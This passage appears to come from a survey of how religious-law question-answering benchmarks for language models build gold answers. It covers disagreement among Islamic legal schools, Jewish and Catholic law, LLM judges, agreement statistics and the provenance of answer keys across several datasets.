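# Constructing gold answers for religious-law question answering benchmarks

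## Religious rulings and how benchmarks score answers

A religious-law benchmark is a fixed set of questions about what a religion's law requires, together with answers that count as correct, called reference answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT), compare its replies with the reference answers, and report the share that match. If a question has only one reference answer, and every reply that departs from it counts as wrong, that answer is called the gold answer. Most of these benchmarks concern Islamic law; Jewish law and the law of the Christian churches have received much less attention. The method works well when someone can write down the right answer in advance, but recognised religious authorities often answer the same question differently, and each answer is correct by the standards of its own tradition.

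The four main Sunni schools of Islamic law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) can draw opposite rulings from the same report. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) presents FiqhQA, a dataset built from these schools' rulings. One question asks for the ruling on a funeral prayer when the body is absent, as when a relative has died abroad. All four schools start from the report that Muhammad prayed the funeral prayer from afar for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died in his own country. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that the law does not prescribe such a prayer, because this one was a special privilege of the Prophet. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that it does, because two authentic hadiths (reports of what Muhammad said and did) establish the prayer, and anyone who calls it a privilege must provide evidence.

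"Prescribe" is slightly misleading here, since no school makes the prayer compulsory for everyone. SeekersGuidance's *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?*, itself a Hanafi answer, reports that the Hanbali school permits it and the Shafi'i school recommends it, so even the two schools that accept the prayer classify it differently. Scholars answering the public today disagree in the same way. Miah, in *Salat al-Janazah lil Ghaib*, gives the Hanafi answer that the prayer is impermissible because the body must be present. Rasheed, in *Funeral Prayer in Absentia*, gives the Shafi'i answer that it is valid if the person praying is away from the dead person's town. An official Jordanian answer, aliftaa.jo's *It is Permissible to Offer the Absentee Funeral Prayer* (2016), sides with the Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists and notes that the other two schools disagree.

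A model might answer that the law does not prescribe the prayer, because the prayer for the Najashi was the Prophet's privilege. A Hanafi teacher would accept this answer. It would earn full marks if the answer key included the Hanafi ruling, but would be marked wrong if the key held only the Shafi'i one. If the two schools disagreed on every question in a test, a model that answered all of them correctly under Hanafi law would score zero against a Shafi'i key. FiqhQA avoids this problem by telling the model which school to follow, but many questions that people ask chatbots don't name a school.

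### How rulings arise in three traditions

Islamic law developed without a legislature. Jurists derive rulings from four sources, which *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) lists as the Qur'an, the example of Muhammad (the Sunnah), scholarly consensus and reasoning by analogy. A ruling (Arabic *hukm*) is the legal verdict that an act is obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden. A school (*madhhab*) is an established tradition of method and doctrine. The four Sunni schools are named after early masters who died between 767 and 855, and Shi'i Muslims have schools of their own. Each school weighs the shared sources by its own rules, so jurists can accept the report about the Najashi and still draw opposite conclusions from it. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Sunni Islam regards its four schools as equally valid.

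The schools also use some terms differently. Most treat *wajib*, meaning a duty, as a synonym for *fard*, but Hanafi jurists give it a separate technical meaning. Atif and colleagues concede that their scoring prompts did not account for this difference.

A school's settled ruling also differs from a fatwa, which is a qualified jurist's answer to a particular person's question. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta illustrates the difference with alcohol in *The craft of Issuing Fatwas*. A jurist working from the texts declares drinking forbidden. A mufti, the scholar who issues fatwas, permits it as the lesser of two harms for someone who would otherwise die. A judge punishes a person who drinks by choice but spares one who had no choice. "Forbidden" and "permitted" can therefore both be correct answers, depending on the questioner's circumstances. According to Dar Al-Ifta, a mufti must also ask about time,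 place, people and conditions. A fatwa may change with any of these if the ruling rests on custom or public interest, but duties that rest on definitive texts, such as prayer and fasting, do not change.

Nothing in this system settles a dispute permanently. According to the encyclopedia entry *Law, Islamic*, a fatwa does not bind the person who asked for it, and a judge's verdict must be carried out but sets no precedent. Fatwas can still become doctrine. *Typology of Fatwas* (Skovgaard Peterson, 2022) describes collections going back to the tenth century whose compilers kept the fatwas that would help to teach and develop a school's positions. A benchmark author who copies a fatwa into an answer key without its circumstances may therefore turn advice for one person into a rule for everybody. Atif and colleagues chose settled rulings over fatwas for much the same reason.

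Jurists disagree about whether two conflicting rulings can both be true. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta reports one view that only one of the rival opinions matches God's judgment, so a mufti who has reasoned his way to an answer should not present it as God's own ruling. On a less favoured view, every qualified mufti who makes the effort reaches an accurate answer. No benchmark can settle this dispute, but researchers can check whether a reply agrees with a given framework, meaning any school, denomination or code by whose standards an answer can be correct.

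Scholars develop halakha, Jewish religious law, by answering questions, as in Islamic law, but halakha has also long had codes. The most widely accepted is the *Shulchan Arukh*, which Joseph Karo wrote in the sixteenth century. Its editions always include glosses by the Polish scholar Moshe Isserles. According to My Jewish Learning, these mark where the law for Ashkenazi Jews differs from the law for the Sephardic world, where Karo was the leading authority. The standard code therefore contains two answers on some questions. For instance, Karo permits rice at Passover, and Isserles records the Ashkenazi custom of avoiding it. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Codification of Law*, halakha has never accepted the idea that a new code cancels earlier rules that conflict with it.

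When the codes and precedents leave a case open, it is decided by a posek, a rabbi with the learning to rule on new questions. Later rabbis draw on these written rulings, called responsa. Authority also differs by movement. Orthodox poskim will extend an old law to a new situation but generally will not overturn it. The American Conservative movement has a law committee whose decisions carry authority, although each rabbi may still interpret the law for their own community. Reform Judaism does not regard halakha as binding, but Reform rabbis still write responsa. Benchmark builders therefore have to choose a community, and often a movement, before they can assign a single answer to a question about halakha.

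Catholic canon law comes closest to supporting a single gold answer. It has a supreme legislator, the pope, and two codes. John Paul II promulgated one in 1983 for the Latin Church, to which most Catholics belong, and the other in 1990 for the twenty-three Eastern Catholic churches (Valdrini, *Roman Catholic Canon Law*). Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, a law exists once the legislator promulgates it, and only the legislator, or someone the legislator has authorized, can interpret it with the force of law. A court's interpretation binds only the people in the case. A later law displaces an earlier one that it directly contradicts, a principle that halakha rejects.

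Even so, some questions remain open. Bishops make law for their own territories, so an answer may hold in one diocese but not in the next. When no law or custom covers a matter, the Code refers the decision-maker to laws on similar matters, general principles, the practice of the Roman Curia (the Church's central administration) and the common opinion of learned persons. If there is real doubt about what a law means, it does not bind anyone. The Code binds only Catholics, so a question about what "Christian law" requires that names no church has the same defect as the funeral question that names no school.

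### How a benchmark marks a reply

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark because the model replies with a letter that a program can check. IslamicMMLU contains 10,013 questions with four options each, so guessing alone scores about 25%. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that this format measures recognition, and that a model may pick the right ruling from a list but fail to produce it without one. For this reason, *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the classical scholarly tradition, provides options for some questions, a source passage for others, and neither for the rest.

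In a religious-law benchmark, an option marked wrong may be another school's ruling. One IslamicMMLU question asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The correct answer is that this is a communal obligation, which some members of a community can discharge for the rest. The wrong options include "recommended", which is the Maliki position, and "individual obligation", which is the Hanbali one. Without the word "Shafi'i", the question would have three right answers. Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 further questions whose four options are each the ruling of a different school. They exclude these from the accuracy score and use them to see which school a model leans towards.

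Open-ended replies are harder to score because two sentences can mean the same thing but share few words. Earlier researchers on Islamic question answering used automatic similarity measures such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words. These measures can miss a contradiction between rulings, because "the law prescribes it" and "the law does not prescribe it" have opposite meanings but very similar wording.

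Many researchers now use an automatic judge instead, a language model that grades another model's reply against a reference answer or a marking scheme. Atif and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the reference answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply was correct given the reference, yes or no. They also asked it to rate how close the two texts were: 1 for contradictory or opposite, 2 for partial agreement, 3 for identical meaning. Their prompt contains neither the question nor the name of the school, so the judge can assess the reply only against the reference answer. If the Hanafi reply on the funeral prayer were paired with the Shafi'i answer as reference, the judge would be right to rate it 1 under those instructions, and the mistake would be in the pairing.

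Fuller replies can also lose marks. Atif and colleagues observe that models, like muftis, often add relevant information nobody asked for, and that such a reply may get a 2 although one could argue for full marks. A reply that sets out all four schools' positions on the funeral prayer could easily be scored this way.

### What agreement statistics measure

A judge can misgrade, so researchers compare its marks with those of human annotators, and the annotators' marks with one another. Raw percentages flatter everybody, because two people handing out marks at random would still coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two graders:

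κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them awards each mark. If two graders agree on 90 of 100 replies and each passes half of the replies, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If they still agree on 90 replies but each passes 90 of the 100, p_e is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.44.

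Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle more than two graders, missing marks, and ordered scales on which marks of 1 and 3 count as a larger disagreement than marks of 1 and 2. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. An alpha of 0.8 means that graders disagree a fifth as much as they would by chance, not that they agree on 80% of items.

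Atif and colleagues had two annotators in each language check a sample of 96 replies, half in English and half in Arabic. They follow the convention that an agreement score of 0.8 or more is highly reliable and a score from 0.667 to 0.8 supports tentative conclusions.

| Comparison | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Human with GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Human with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.73 | 0.46 |

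GPT-4o agreed with the Arabic annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a reasonable argument for using it as the judge. But the annotators' agreement with each other was only just above the lower threshold, and 48 replies per language is a small sample.

Even a high agreement score, such as 0.8, shows only that the graders apply the key in the same way, not that the key is right or that it is the only right one. Two careful annotators working from a Shafi'i reference answer will agree perfectly in marking the Hanafi reply on the funeral prayer wrong. Annotators who trained in one school and judge rulings from their own knowledge may also agree because they had the same teachers. A low score is just as ambiguous when the annotators come from different schools, since it may reflect the schools' disagreement rather than carelessness. An average over a whole dataset can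 also hide the problem if most questions are uncontroversial and the graders disagree only on those where the frameworks give materially different rulings.

### Three kinds of error

A benchmark can mark answers "incorrect" for quite different failures. A model might support its answer on the funeral prayer with a hadith that does not exist. It might falsely state that the Hanafi school prescribes the prayer. Or it might give the Hanafi ruling when the question names no school and the answer key contains the Shafi'i one.

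Inventing a source is a familiar fault of language models, usually called hallucination. Elmahjub and colleagues use the word broadly to cover fabricated rulings, wrongly cited texts and opinions attributed to the wrong scholar, so their hallucination rates include some misreporting. Abdelaal and colleagues use the term "madhab confusion" for a common kind of misreporting, in which a model is asked for one school's ruling and returns another's. They treat this as a genuine error, but they write that a model that fails only because the benchmark expected a different school is "not exhibiting error" and is reflecting the plurality of the tradition.

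Whether an answer misreports a school or gives another school's ruling depends on the wording of the question and the reply. "The law does not prescribe it" is a sound Hanafi answer to an open question but a wrong answer to a question about Shafi'i law. "Scholars agree that the law does not prescribe it" is wrong in either case, because they disagree. Scoring therefore depends heavily on how a model presents disagreement and how certain it sounds. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), a study of chatbot answers on contested subjects such as music, also finds problems in both areas that go beyond hallucination.

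Benchmark builders agree that inventing sources and misreporting a school's position are errors, but they disagree about how to score a reply whose ruling comes from a recognised framework other than the one behind the gold answer. The first and simplest of five positions is to write one gold answer per question and fail every reply that departs from it. The second is to include only questions on which the authorities agree. The third is to name the school in the question, as FiqhQA does, so that each school has one correct answer. The fourth is to list several correct answers, each tagged with its school, and either pass a reply that matches any of them (any-valid scoring) or also require it to say whose ruling it gives (attributed scoring). The fifth is to leave the ruling unscored and mark whether the model cites real, relevant sources and refers the questioner to a qualified authority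 when the matter calls for one.

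## Who writes the reference answers

Benchmark builders usually take their reference answers from a text that already contains rulings, and rarely ask a jurist to rule on each question from scratch. They choose the text, extract rulings, rewrite each one as a question and an answer, and have somebody review the result. Any of these steps can make the answer key reflect a particular school of law, often without anyone intending it.

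Schools of Islamic law disagree about the funeral prayer for an absent person, so a reference answer about it can go wrong at several stages. A builder who chooses a Hanafi manual will end up with a key in which the prayer is not prescribed. Choosing a book that compares all four schools avoids this, but whoever extracts the rulings may swap those of two schools. An editor who drops the words "according to the Hanafis" when rewriting the answer turns one school's position into a general statement about Islamic law. A reviewer who studied Shafi'i law may approve a Shafi'i answer without noticing that the question names no school.

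### One professor and 38 books

For IslamicLegalBench, Elmahjub and colleagues surveyed 60 books of jurisprudence and kept 38. They wanted books with authority inside their own school, and enough books on each of the benchmark's subjects: contracts, family law, property, torts, crime and finance. They also wanted a range of periods, from the eighth century to the present, and of genres, from short manuals to long commentaries and fatwa collections. They left out books on ritual alone and books that largely repeated another work of the same school. They also excluded books so common online that models had probably memorised them, unless a comparison between schools required them.

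The final list has ten Hanafi books, eight Maliki, six Hanbali, five Shafi'i, four Twelver Shi'i, three Zaydi and two Zahiri. (One table in the paper gives nine Hanafi books, but only ten brings the total to 38.) The Zaydis are a second Shi'i school, and the Zahiris are a small Sunni school known for reading texts literally. Both Zahiri books are by Ibn Hazm, so the benchmark's "Zahiri position" is based on him alone. Elsewhere the paper counts the seven schools as four Sunni and three Shi'i, which wrongly classes the Zahiris as Shi'i.

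Elmahjub and colleagues attribute these proportions to which texts are available digitally, and say they don't imply that any school matters more. This explanation is in tension with their aim of favoring books that are hard to find in machine-readable form, so that models could not have seen them in training.

An associate professor of law who specialises in Islamic jurisprudence then read all 38 books and wrote 271 question-answer pairs by hand. The paper gives the professor's post and field but no school. Each pair has a record of its book, author, school and period, and the prompt includes this information where the question needs it. For example, a prompt may identify the source as the *Mukhtasar* of al-Quduri, an eleventh-century Hanafi manual. Disagreement between schools then cannot give the question two right answers, because it asks only what al-Quduri wrote.

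Under the same professor's supervision, the team turned the 271 pairs into 749 test items, mostly by filling in templates and rewriting the results. They set 31 aside as worked examples for prompts, which left 718. Most of these do not ask for a ruling:

- 267 ask whether a named book discusses a given concept.
- 101 ask for a book's author, school or century.
- 83 ask things like whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion.
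- 51 contain a deliberate mistake that the model should catch, such as a question calling a well-known Hanafi work "major Maliki".
- 216 ask for rules, conditions, reasons or applications.

Only five questions in the last group compare schools, and the sample question for those five contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, both Hanafi authorities. So the benchmark draws on seven schools but contains very little about how they disagree.

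The team did not have a second person extract answers from the same books, reasoning that they didn't need to measure agreement between annotators because the professor took the answers directly from authoritative sources. This is fair enough for the century in which a book appeared, but less convincing for legal content, because a long commentary may report several opinions and somebody has to decide which one is the book's position. The professor also had to translate Arabic legal prose into English and decide which elements of an answer were essential.

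One of the paper's examples shows how those decisions can affect a model's score. The question asks for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a valid *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. The reference answer, from al-Quduri, lists six conditions and two further requirements. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the availability of the goods and the place of delivery, and lost marks for inventing both. Under the scoring rules, the reference answer is the only basis for deciding what a model has invented. If the professor had overlooked a condition on the page, a model that included it would get the same mark as a model that made one up. Having a second person read the same page would be an easy safeguard.

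Elmahjub and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 between two Islamic law experts, but the two were grading 140 model replies against the finished key. In their discussion of limitations, they write that experts validated the reference answers, but they describe no second reading of the books in their account of the construction. Other jurists can't easily check the key themselves, because the team released only a fifth of the items and kept the rest private to prevent developers from training models on them and contaminating the scores.

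### Language models and one encyclopedia

Abdelaal and colleagues needed 4,000 questions for the jurisprudence track of IslamicMMLU, far more than one professor could write. They used one source, *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools* by 'Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri, which al-Azhar University in Cairo commissioned. It runs to 2,221 pages in 1,043 sections and reports the position of each Sunni school topic by topic. The extraction went as follows:

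1. GPT-4.1 sorted the sections and found that about 60% contained rulings. The rest were commentary, philosophical discussion or cross-references.
2. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each read the useful sections separately. They recorded every school's ruling, its legal category, the parts of the act and the evidence for it.
3. A program lined up the three sets of records and settled differences by majority vote.
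4. A reasoning model, o1, compared the results with al-Jaziri's text, looking for rulings under the wrong school, wrong numbers and similar slips. It passed 85% of the records, sent 12% to another model, o3, for repair, and rejected 3%.

This left 2,163 rulings on 797 topics. GPT-5.1 then wrote questions from the rulings, and each question was checked against fixed rules and again by a language model.

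As the last step, a professor of comparative jurisprudence at al-Azhar reviewed a sample of 213 questions and their answers, covering all five question types, and approved 207 (97.2%). Three needed small revisions. The professor rejected the other three for factual errors. Two attributed a ruling to the wrong school, and one had too little support in the source.

An approval rate of 97% is good, but the sample covers only about 5% of the track. If the sample is typical, roughly 56 of the 4,000 questions contain factual errors, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 160. Two of the three rejected questions attributed rulings to the wrong school, which is the error the o1 check was supposed to catch. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that several reviewers would have been better than one.

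They also criticise FiqhQA because a single language model wrote its answers, so the benchmark may measure how far other models agree with that one. Their own pipeline is open to a version of this objection, though a milder one because its models were given the book and did not answer from memory. OpenAI made all five models in the pipeline, and three of them are also among the 26 models that the benchmark tests. A majority vote removes random errors but not a misreading that related models share. Still, the answer key evidently does more than reproduce what GPT-5.1 would answer from memory. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions, but it answered only 81.5% of the scored ones correctly when tested without the book, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 89.1%.

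Because this track relies on a single book, "the Maliki position" means the position al-Jaziri reports as Maliki. Abdelaal and colleagues concede that this leaves out minority opinions within each school, regional variation and contemporary legal reasoning. If al-Jaziri misreports a school, o1 will confirm the mistake because it checks against his book, and only a jurist who knows the school from other books can catch the error.

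The book also determines the subject matter, because the number of questions on each topic follows the space al-Jaziri gives it. Prayer accounts for 34% of the questions, family law for 20%, and criminal law for 5%. IslamicLegalBench excluded books devoted only to ritual and concentrated on contracts and similar matters. A model could easily do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, without knowing any school better than another, because their builders mean different things by Islamic law.

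### Scholars with a drafting model

Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) used both people and a model to build IslamicTurathBench, which they present in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Three professors of Islamic Studies chose 35 books in seven disciplines. A researcher with a master's degree read them closely and picked out passages that each contained a testable idea. She had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions from each passage, with instructions about difficulty and format, then discarded unsuitable drafts and edited the Arabic of the rest. The professors then reviewed the questions in their own fields. The paper calls the 3,465 items "expert-authored", which describes the selection and final wording more accurately than the first drafts, since Gemini wrote those.

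After this review, the team ran the benchmark on several models and used the results to look for errors in the answer key. They flagged a question if two leading models both did badly on it, if two automatic judges disagreed sharply about a reply, or if the question did not seem to match its passage. The experts reviewed the 462 flagged questions, found nothing wrong with 350, and corrected the other 112, or 3.2% of the benchmark. They revised 78 reference answers and changed the correct option in 12 multiple-choice questions, often rewording the question as well. Agreement among the experts during the audit was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81).

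These figures suggest that answers taken straight from authoritative books need a second reading, and they are the best available evidence on the question. Trained scholars had worked from named books and professors had approved the results, yet dozens of reference answers still needed revision. The true error rate is probably above 3.2%, since the audit covered only the questions flagged in the trial run. The audit would also tend to miss mistakes that the models share with the answer key, because the models score well on those questions and nothing looks suspicious.

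The audit also could not show which school the answers follow, because the professors had already determined that by choosing the books. All six works in the jurisprudence section are by Shafi'i authors, including al-Nawawi's thirteenth-century *Minhaj al-Talibin*, two sixteenth-century commentaries, and a modern textbook with the school's name in its title. Gaben and colleagues state that the questions are bound to these books and do not cover every school, but they do not mention that all the books belong to the same one. The review criteria require a question to name its source, author or school where the answer would otherwise be unclear, which should prevent unfair marking of individual replies. The overall jurisprudence score still measures performance on Shafi'i law, which readers cannot tell from the column heading "jurisprudence" alone.

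Unlike the previous two benchmarks, this one has been published in full, with the answer to every question and the title of its source. A Maliki or Hanafi scholar can therefore check the answers and object to them.

### Fatwa websites

Unlike books, websites where muftis answer the public offer tens of thousands of real questions in the askers' own words, each with an answer attached. A researcher who needs a large dataset can use them with almost no extraction.

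Qamar, Latif and Latif (2024), in *A Benchmark Dataset with Larger Context for Non-Factoid Question-Answering over Islamic Text*, collected more than 73,000 pairs in this way from IslamQA.org. They removed duplicates, as well as Arabic versions of answers that also appeared in English. They describe the answers as the work of Muslim scholars applying Islamic law. Their dataset has three columns, for the question, the answer and a "context" of religious texts, but none for the mufti or the school.

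The researchers, rather than the mufti, supplied the evidence in the context column. They used a statistical method to sort questions, hadiths and passages of Qur'an commentary into eight topics, such as prayer, marriage and finance. To each question they then attached the three hadiths and three commentary passages on the same topic with the most similar wording. Reviewers checked 2,463 of the topic labels and found that about two-thirds were right overall, but fewer than one in five were right for the topic "family".

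In one example, an office worker has nowhere to perform the ritual washing before prayer except the toilet area. The worker asks whether washing there is allowed, and whether wiping over one's shoes can replace taking them off to wash the feet. The scholar replies that a place counts as clean unless there is visible dirt, and that one may wipe over shoes only if they cover the ankles, as boots do. The attached commentary is about the people of Medina staying behind from a military expedition. The attached hadiths report that Muhammad wiped over his shoes, and on another occasion over his socks and sandals. On their face, these reports conflict with the scholar's ankle requirement. The scholar presumably had a legal rule for reconciling the two, but the dataset contains neither the rule nor the school it came from.

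This gap makes the results hard to interpret. Qamar and colleagues trained four small language models on the data and asked Islamic scholars and language experts to compare the models' verdicts with those on the website. The verdicts agreed in only 11% to 22% of cases. The models were weak by current standards, and most mismatches were probably errors. But some may have been correct under another school, and nobody can count those without a record of the school.

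According to Gaben and colleagues, QIAS 2025, a competition in which research teams worked on a common dataset, also drew its inheritance questions from fatwas on the website IslamWeb and from worked inheritance cases. They say a second part uses 25 traditional reference works. Elmahjub and colleagues add that the inheritance data come from 32,000 fatwas and that specialists in inheritance law verified them. That is a stronger check than Qamar and colleagues report for their answers. Seven of the eight people who wrote the IslamicTurathBench paper also co-wrote the overview of QIAS.

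Elmahjub and colleagues object to datasets that rely on a single fatwa source because such datasets risk creating a "legal monoculture". If a website's muftis share a school or an outlook, a dataset copied from it presents their answers as Islamic law in general and omits other positions. Elmahjub and colleagues classify this as a representational harm, meaning that a system misrepresents a group even when no individual receives a bad decision.

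The harm grows when the same source is used for both training and testing. About 20,000 of the QIAS inheritance questions are for training and 1,000 are for the final test. A model trained on the first set can learn the habits of one website's muftis and then score highly by reproducing them. The score would look like knowledge of inheritance law and would not show that a mufti trained elsewhere might have answered some cases differently.

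The size of the problem is hard to judge because researchers seldom establish which school a site's answers follow. Elmahjub and colleagues suspect that reliance on sites like IslamQA.org explains why GPT-4o did better on Hanafi than on Maliki rulings in FiqhQA. They do not test this, and their bibliography describes the site as covering all four Sunni schools. Even an accurate label for a whole site would not be enough if muftis of several schools write for it. A benchmark builder would need the school of each fatwa and, where possible, the name of the mufti.

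The objection also applies to sources other than websites. Al-Jaziri's encyclopedia is a single source, and the six Shafi'i books in IslamicTurathBench are close to one. MizanQA, a set of about 1,700 questions from Moroccan legal exams, follows mainly the Maliki school along with Moroccan civil and customary law, because that is what the exams cover. But readers can find out which school an answer in these sources belongs to, which they can't do with the IslamQA.org data. Al-Jaziri names the school beside each ruling, and the Shafi'i books all belong to one known school. A benchmark builder who starts from such a source can keep or discard the label, whereas one who starts from unlabelled fatwas would need a jurist to label them one at a time.

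### Jewish and Christian material

Jewish and Christian law have had far less of this attention. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier benchmarks that test models on religious knowledge, and the three it names are all Islamic. Its own benchmark covers eight traditions, including Judaism, Roman Catholicism, Eastern Christianity and Protestantism, but does not test halakha or canon law. Each of its 555 scenarios is a personal dilemma that a believer might bring to an AI assistant, not a direct question about doctrine.

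Each test has two rounds. The model answers the dilemma, then answers again after the user pushes back, for instance with flattery or a false claim about what the religion teaches. The researchers run each test under three conditions. In the first, the model receives no information about the user's religion. In the second, it receives one line identifying the user as, for example, a practising Jew who wants to live by their faith. In the third, it receives a one-page guide to good counsel in that tradition. Two automatic judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, score the conversation from −1, for advice that goes against the user's tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise companion in that tradition would endorse.

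The reference answer for each scenario is a short marking guide that cites the relevant religious texts, states the direction good advice should take, and sometimes fixes the score for particular replies. In one Catholic scenario, the user must decide on behalf of a dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal. The guide cites the Catechism and two other Church documents. A reply that helps to bring about the father's death scores −1. A reply that says only that the Church forbids euthanasia and that the user should ask a priest scores 0 at best, because it offers neither palliative care nor company. A benchmark that scored rulings would give that second reply full marks.

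A language model drafts the scenarios and marking guides from a main text for each tradition, directed by an author responsible for that tradition. Kadous and colleagues decided against using Karo's code, the *Shulchan Arukh*, for Judaism, although it was the obvious choice. They argue that no legal code can give an accurate verdict without the commentaries and responsa through which rabbis apply it. They also feared that a code would make every dilemma look like a legal problem when many call for ethical advice.

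The authors chose *Mesillat Yesharim* ("The Path of the Upright"), which they consider the most widely studied work of *mussar*, the Jewish literature of ethical self-improvement, among Jews worldwide. Moshe Chaim Luzzatto published it in 1738, and its 26 chapters describe a ladder of virtues. Where a dilemma does depend on halakha or related rules about speech, the marking guide also cites other authorities, such as Yisrael Meir Kagan on gossip. Where there is a genuine dispute, it refers the user to their own rabbi.

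The first of these reasons is persuasive, and it counts against any benchmark that copies single answers out of a code. But choosing an ethical text mostly postpones the problem of differences between movements. The one-line description identifies the user as a practising Jew without specifying whether they are Orthodox, Conservative or Reform, and those movements disagree about whether halakha is binding at all. Sending disputed matters to the user's own rabbi is a sensible way round this, as long as whoever writes the marking guide recognises which matters are disputed.

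For Catholics, the team used the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which John Paul II promulgated in 1992, mainly because of its authority. Bishops drafted it and the pope issued it as a sure norm for teaching the faith, so it is the Church's own summary rather than the manual of one theological school. No devotional classic has the same standing across the Latin Church. Its 2,865 paragraphs are also numbered and printed with their sources, so a marking guide can cite an exact passage. The team treats the Catechism as a norm more than a source of pastoral advice, and uses other works, including the 1983 Code of Canon Law and the *Spiritual Exercises* of Ignatius of Loyola, only to supplement it.

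The Sunni scenarios are based on *Riyad al-Salihin*, al-Nawawi's collection of Qur'anic verses and hadiths on character. Al-Nawawi also wrote a legal manual that is among the Shafi'i books in IslamicTurathBench, but Muslims of every legal school study this collection. Kadous and colleagues argue that this keeps the scenarios out of current scholarly disputes. That may be true for questions of character, but they also report that the Sunni and Catholic scenarios include more questions of religious law than the Eastern Christian ones do. On those questions, scholars can accept the same hadith and still disagree about the ruling, as with the report about the Najashi.

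Experts have so far reviewed the material for three of the eight traditions. Each reviewer reads the main source document and the one-page guide, then ten scenarios, checking the dilemma, the user's pushback, the marking guide and the judges' verdicts in each. Waleed Kadous, who has studied the Islamic sciences for fifteen years with the American scholar Jamaaluddin Zarabozo, reviewed the Sunni material. Daniel Slate, who has spent many years in religious study in Israel and America, reviewed the Jewish material, and Walter Scheirer, who studies how language models handle Catholic discourse, reviewed the Catholic material. All three co-wrote the paper, which describes their review as a team audit, not an independent review. Review of the other five traditions was still under way when the team submitted the paper. These include the Protestant set, which keeps only questions on which seven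 Protestant traditions give the same advice.

Slate's review led to corrections in the Jewish guide and in the marking guides of four scenarios. If those four were among the ten in the sample, the other 38 probably contain errors too. The corrections made little difference to the results. When the judges rescored the replies, the averages moved by less than they do when the same judge rescores them with unchanged guides. But the averages can stay nearly the same while individual marking guides are wrong, and someone who wants to know whether a model gives sound advice on a particular matter needs the guide for that matter to be right.

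The quality of the marking guides also affects comparisons between religions. With the one-page guide in the prompt, the five models averaged +0.91 on Eastern Christian scenarios and +0.68 on Sunni ones. Kadous and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to insist on a binding rule than to offer spiritual encouragement, but concede that the Sunni marking guides may be stricter. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, and one reviewer's reading of ten Sunni scenarios out of 140 does not help much. Having an outside jurist compare the strictness of both sets of guides would be more useful than another round of automatic judging.

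The table sets out where each key comes from. For IslamicMMLU and IslamicTurathBench it covers only the jurisprudence questions.

| Dataset | Source | Writer | School or movement | Reviewer of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicLegalBench | 38 books of jurisprudence | One law professor | Seven Islamic schools | The same professor supervised; no second extraction |
| IslamicMMLU | Al-Jaziri's encyclopedia | OpenAI models | Four Sunni schools | One al-Azhar professor, for 213 of 4,000 questions |
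| IslamicTurathBench | Six books | Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted; a researcher selected and edited | Shafi'i | Professors of Islamic Studies |
| Qamar and colleagues | IslamQA.org | The website's scholars | Not recorded | None reported |
| QIAS 2025, inheritance | IslamWeb fatwas and worked cases | The website's muftis, for the fatwas | Sunni | Specialists in inheritance law |
| FaithfulBench, Sunni | *Riyad al-Salihin* | A language model under an author's direction | Sunni, no legal school named | One of the paper's authors, for 10 of 140 scenarios |
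| FaithfulBench, Jewish | *Mesillat Yesharim* | A language model under an author's direction | No movement named | One of the paper's authors, for 10 of 48 scenarios |
| FaithfulBench, Catholic | *Catechism of the Catholic Church* | A language model under an author's direction | Roman Catholic | One of the paper's authors, for 10 of 76 scenarios |

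## One gold answer per question

A single gold answer to the question about the absent funeral prayer is unfair to half of the Sunni schools, but many questions about religious law do have a single correct answer. For instance, the time for the dawn prayer begins at true dawn, and an answer that puts it at sunrise is wrong.

For questions of this kind, a single gold answer has advantages. Marking takes little effort, and if the answer is a letter or a number, a program can do it, so two teams that grade the same replies will always report the same score. Short answers also make gaps in a model's knowledge easier to detect. A model that hasn't learned the rule must either answer wrongly or decline to answer, whereas a long reply can hide an invented claim among true statements. Some questions also need one answer for practical reasons, such as how to divide an inheritance, which a family can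 pay out only once.

The advantages count for little if the key is arbitrary, so a defender of this position also needs a claim about authority:

1. Some person, body or text has a recognised power to decide questions in the field.
2. The question falls within that power.
3. The decision binds the person who is asking.
4. The decision is therefore the right answer for that person, and a reply that departs from it is wrong.

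If all the authorities agree, it doesn't matter which of them decides. The argument has to do its work on the remaining questions.

### IslamicFaithQA

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) presents IslamicFaithQA, a benchmark of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short gold answer. The benchmark is meant to measure how often models invent things when they write freely, which multiple-choice questions cannot show.

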